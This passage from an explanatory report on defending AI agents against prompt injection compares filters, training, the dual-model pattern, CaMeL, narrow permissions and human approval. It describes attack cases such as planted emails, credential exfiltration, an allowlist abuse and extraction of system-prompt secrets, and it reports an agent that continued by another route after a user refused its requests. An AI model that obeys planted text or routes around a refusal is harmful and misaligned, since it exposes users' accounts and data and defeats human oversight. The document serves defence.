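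Without any defence, the revised attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, so PIGuard roughly halved their success rate. If a filter did the same for the support assistant, m would fall from 1 to 0.5 percent, and the yearly chance of a stolen account would fall from 91 to 70 percent.

PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agents needed. With PIGuard or a third filter, ProtectAI, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by a quarter to a half on every model. Other filters caused smaller drops. In the 40 rewritten cases that Chang and colleagues tried on GPT-5.6-Luna, three attacks got past PromptArmor, which uses a language model as the filter, and three got past a small classifier based on a model called DeBERTa. The agent completed 90 percent of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40 percent with the classifier.

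The risk depends as much on the kind of request as on the filter. Ma and colleagues separated tasks in which the user specifies the whole action from those in which the user leaves it to the content, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded 17.3 percent of the time on the first kind and 54.2 percent on the second. When the content is meant to determine the action, an attacker can word a request as ordinary data, which leaves little for a filter to detect if it looks for instructions. The support assistant's standing task of dealing with each incoming message is an extreme case of the second kind.

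OpenAI uses training to protect Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. This model can try each attack in a simulator, read the agent's response and private reasoning, and revise the attack before submitting it. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after the training.

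Anthropic combines training with filters in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the outside test in which no attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Even with every safeguard off, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the three models in the test. The test therefore shows very little about what auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks on an older Claude model, and attacks tuned on the current models might succeed more often. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 5.83 percent of the same attacks in the comparable setting of OpenAI's Codex.

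### The dual-model pattern

Another approach accepts that a model will sometimes follow planted text, and arranges the software so that the model reading the text can't choose any actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models and an ordinary program, the controller, that passes information between them. The privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works like this:

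1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as VAR1. It gives the privileged model the label but not the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller has the quarantined model write one.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
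5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

An instruction in the email could spoil the summary, but it could not cause a tool call, because the privileged model receives only the labels. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

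It also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in them, the model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model's plan is unchanged, but the document goes to the wrong person. The email to the support assistant works the same way, because it changes only the details of an ordinary reset.

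### How CaMeL closes the gap

The DeepMind researchers designed a system called CaMeL to deal with this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
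2. A special interpreter runs the program one step at a time.
3. At the second step, the quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. The email is untrusted, so the address extracted from it is untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. The policy might allow a message to a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

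In this design, the attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false address, but the interpreter treats that address as untrusted however the email is worded. The protection comes from ordinary code and a policy that somebody has to write, and the interpreter will enforce that policy even if it is wrong.

CaMeL does not fit the support assistant directly. Its privileged model writes a plan from a request, and "deal with this email" lets the stranger who sent the email determine the plan. Willison's dual-model pattern offers a way round this by letting the quarantined model pass on an answer from a fixed list, which software can verify. The quarantined model could label each email "reset request", "billing question" or "other". Staff would handle everything labelled "other". An ordinary program would handle resets by sending a link to the address on file, so a stranger could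 influence the label but not supply an address.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

CaMeL's designers claim that it effectively solves the AgentDojo tests, though they also write that it does not fully solve prompt injection. Another group, Ma and colleagues, measured attack success rates between zero and 1.8 percent, which supports the security claim. But with CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini completed about 60 percent fewer ordinary tasks (26.3 percent of them, compared with 66.7 percent without it), and the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed about a third fewer (52.6 percent, compared with 77.2 percent).

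In the 40 cases that Chang and colleagues rewrote, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from seven to one, and the agent using it completed 27.5 percent of its tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna is newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so CaMeL's effect on task completion seems to depend on the tasks as well as the model.

Less strict designs leave the agent more useful. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call for a given request, and ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. Each reduced task completion by no more than seven percentage points. The revised attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini, well below the rates for the filters. Four of the researchers behind AutoDojo also designed ROPE, so ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM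 Agents* (2026), a preliminary study that has not been peer reviewed, likewise found that one defence enforced outside the model remained effective when the attacker adapted. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for fixed attacks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent gave tasks to two others, one that queried a database of job applicants and one that sent notifications. All three ran CaMeL, but without policies on where data could go. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An instruction planted in the database passed through two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request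 as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to Julie.

The support company would have the same problem if one agent read the mail and asked another to reset accounts. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

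### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Permissions affect both a and L, since they determine what a successful injection can do and how much it can reach. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. A stranger who emails the support company is entitled only to ask for a link to be sent to the address on file, so the assistant should be able to do no more than that while it reads his email.

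The software could enforce this by finding the record that matches the sender's address and issuing an access token that works only for that record and expires after a few minutes. An attacker who wrote from his own address could then reach only his own account. If he forged the victim's address, the link would still go to the victim. The short expiry would protect more against theft of the token than against its misuse.

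With this restriction, some honest customers need a person's help. If ten customers a month have lost their old mailbox and each takes a staff member 15 minutes, the restriction adds 30 hours of work a year. For most companies, that work would cost much less than the $12,000 in the first row of the estimate.

Credentials should also stay out of the context. Deep and colleagues put three secrets in the system prompts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had their normal safety settings on but no added defence, and an automated attacker extracted all three secrets from every model. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where its code runs. For each session, the machine gets a token with narrower access, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

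An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why such limits matter even with a resistant model. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps and one step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. It had been trained to do what its user asks, and the instruction came from the user. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have protected the credentials regardless of what Claude did.

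Lists of permitted destinations can allow more than they appear to, though. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work. An outside report showed that an attacker could plant a file containing their own key for that service and an instruction to use the key to upload the user's files. Because the destination was on the list, the software let the files go to the attacker's account. Anthropic now has a program inside the virtual machine reject any request that doesn't carry the session's own token.

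### Checks in the software that receives the request

The program that carries out a tool call can check the values in it, which reduces a. The reset tool could refuse any address that isn't on file and allow one reset per account per day. These checks work best when they cover totals as well as single requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a large payment into small ones succeeded every time when the system limited only the size of each payment, and never when it also limited their sum.

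A fixed check takes little effort to write when the permitted actions are easy to define, as they are for password resets. Writing one for a mailbox agent is much harder because its owner may want to email almost anyone.

### Human approval and habit

Requiring a person's approval also reduces a, provided that the person refuses the harmful request. Willison warned in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the evidence since then mostly supports him. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment in which only 13.6 percent of 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command is more direct evidence. The testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

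Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If the support company's reviewers did only as well as the testers, the yearly chance of a stolen account would fall from 91 to 88 percent. A checker that stopped 89 percent of harmful resets would lower it to 23 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since the experiment involved programming commands rather than resets.

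Reviewers at the support company would also have little practice at spotting harmful requests. Suppose they approve 2,000 genuine resets a month. With 2.4 harmful requests a year, they would see one for every 10,000 genuine ones, or one every five months.

The content of the approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do, and a few involved both. A reviewer who sees only "Send reset link?" can't judge whether the action is safe, but would have a reason to stop if the request showed that the link was going to an address the customer has never used.

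Asking less often can help, but *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that this works only if the remaining requests are the important ones. People do pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. The support company could send links to known addresses automatically and ask staff to approve only those going to new addresses. A refusal also has to be final. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

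### What companies use in late 2026

| Defence | Input it reduces | Cost in usefulness | Use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | m | Some harmless requests refused | Atlas and the Claude models |
| Filters on incoming text | m | From little to half of all tasks, depending on the filter | Claude Code, among others |
| Dual-model pattern and CaMeL | a | A third or more of tasks in some tests | Not among the published defences of Atlas or Claude |
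| Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials | a and L | Exceptions need a person | Claude Cowork |
| Checks in the receiving software | a | Unusual but honest requests fail | Claude Cowork's check on session tokens |
| Human approval | a | Interruptions and delay | Atlas, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI |

The balance between these defences is changing quickly. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described adjusting screening to each action's risk as an academic idea that no product used. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which does something similar, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because a classifier will miss some harmful actions.

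### Designing for a problem that may not go away

Neither OpenAI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI compares it to online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC's David C argues that companies will have to manage it as a permanent risk, and advises them to be wary of any product that claims to stop it.

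OpenAI is optimistic that finding attacks early and training against them will keep making attacks harder and more expensive, and it hopes people will eventually trust its agent as they would a security-conscious colleague. David C puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model. OpenAI has more reason to rely on a better model because it sells a browser agent whose value depends on wide access. David C's advice is easier to follow for a company that cannot retrain the model.

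Both views imply that m will never be zero, so a cautious designer should work out what would happen if it were 1. David C says that in the worst case, the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. With the original reset tool, 240 hostile emails would then lead to 240 stolen accounts and, on the assumed figures, a loss of $1.2 million. If the tool can send links only to addresses on file, the same emails would lead to 240 unwanted links and some complaints. The company could accept that result without knowing how resistant its model is to prompt injection.

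The owner can also use the worst case to decide when to leave a feature out. If a mailbox agent has to read strangers' mail, search private messages and write to anyone, the worst case is serious whatever the settings. She can drop one of those abilities, as Meta's Rule of Two would require, or have a person approve each message. If neither is practical and she can't accept the loss, David C says a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

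"Never fully solved" refers to the model's tendency to follow planted text, but a company can still rule out a particular harm, as it can by restricting the reset tool.

### Signs that a defence is failing

Failed tool calls are one of the earliest warnings of an attack. David C expects most attackers to need several tries, so a run of refused resets or badly formed calls may mean someone is testing the system. The company should investigate these failures even though the defence worked each time.

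A log that shows no leaks is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, because secrets leaked suddenly in Deep and colleagues' long campaigns. Fragments of the system prompt tended to leak first, so a reply that repeats a line of the assistant's instructions deserves attention even if the line is harmless.

A successful attack may leave only an authorised request in the log, so the company has to record what the model read as well as what it did. Strong isolation can make this harder. Anthropic's business customers, for example, found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

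Human approval can gradually stop working as a defence while the logs still show a person agreeing to everything. Warning signs include approvals that take only a second or two and a growing list of actions that users have told the software to stop asking about. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

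A filter that blocks too much legitimate mail can also fail, because staff will look for ways around it. The company should track how many legitimate requests the assistant completes, and repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or connects another agent.

The support company can also set a trap by creating a fake customer and mentioning the account only in places that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. Nobody would have an honest reason to request a reset for that customer, so a single request would mean that information about the account had leaked. Anthropic's staff did something similar when they discussed the working prompt from their February exercise on Slack. They added a unique string to the thread so that they would notice if one of the agents that read Slack picked it up.
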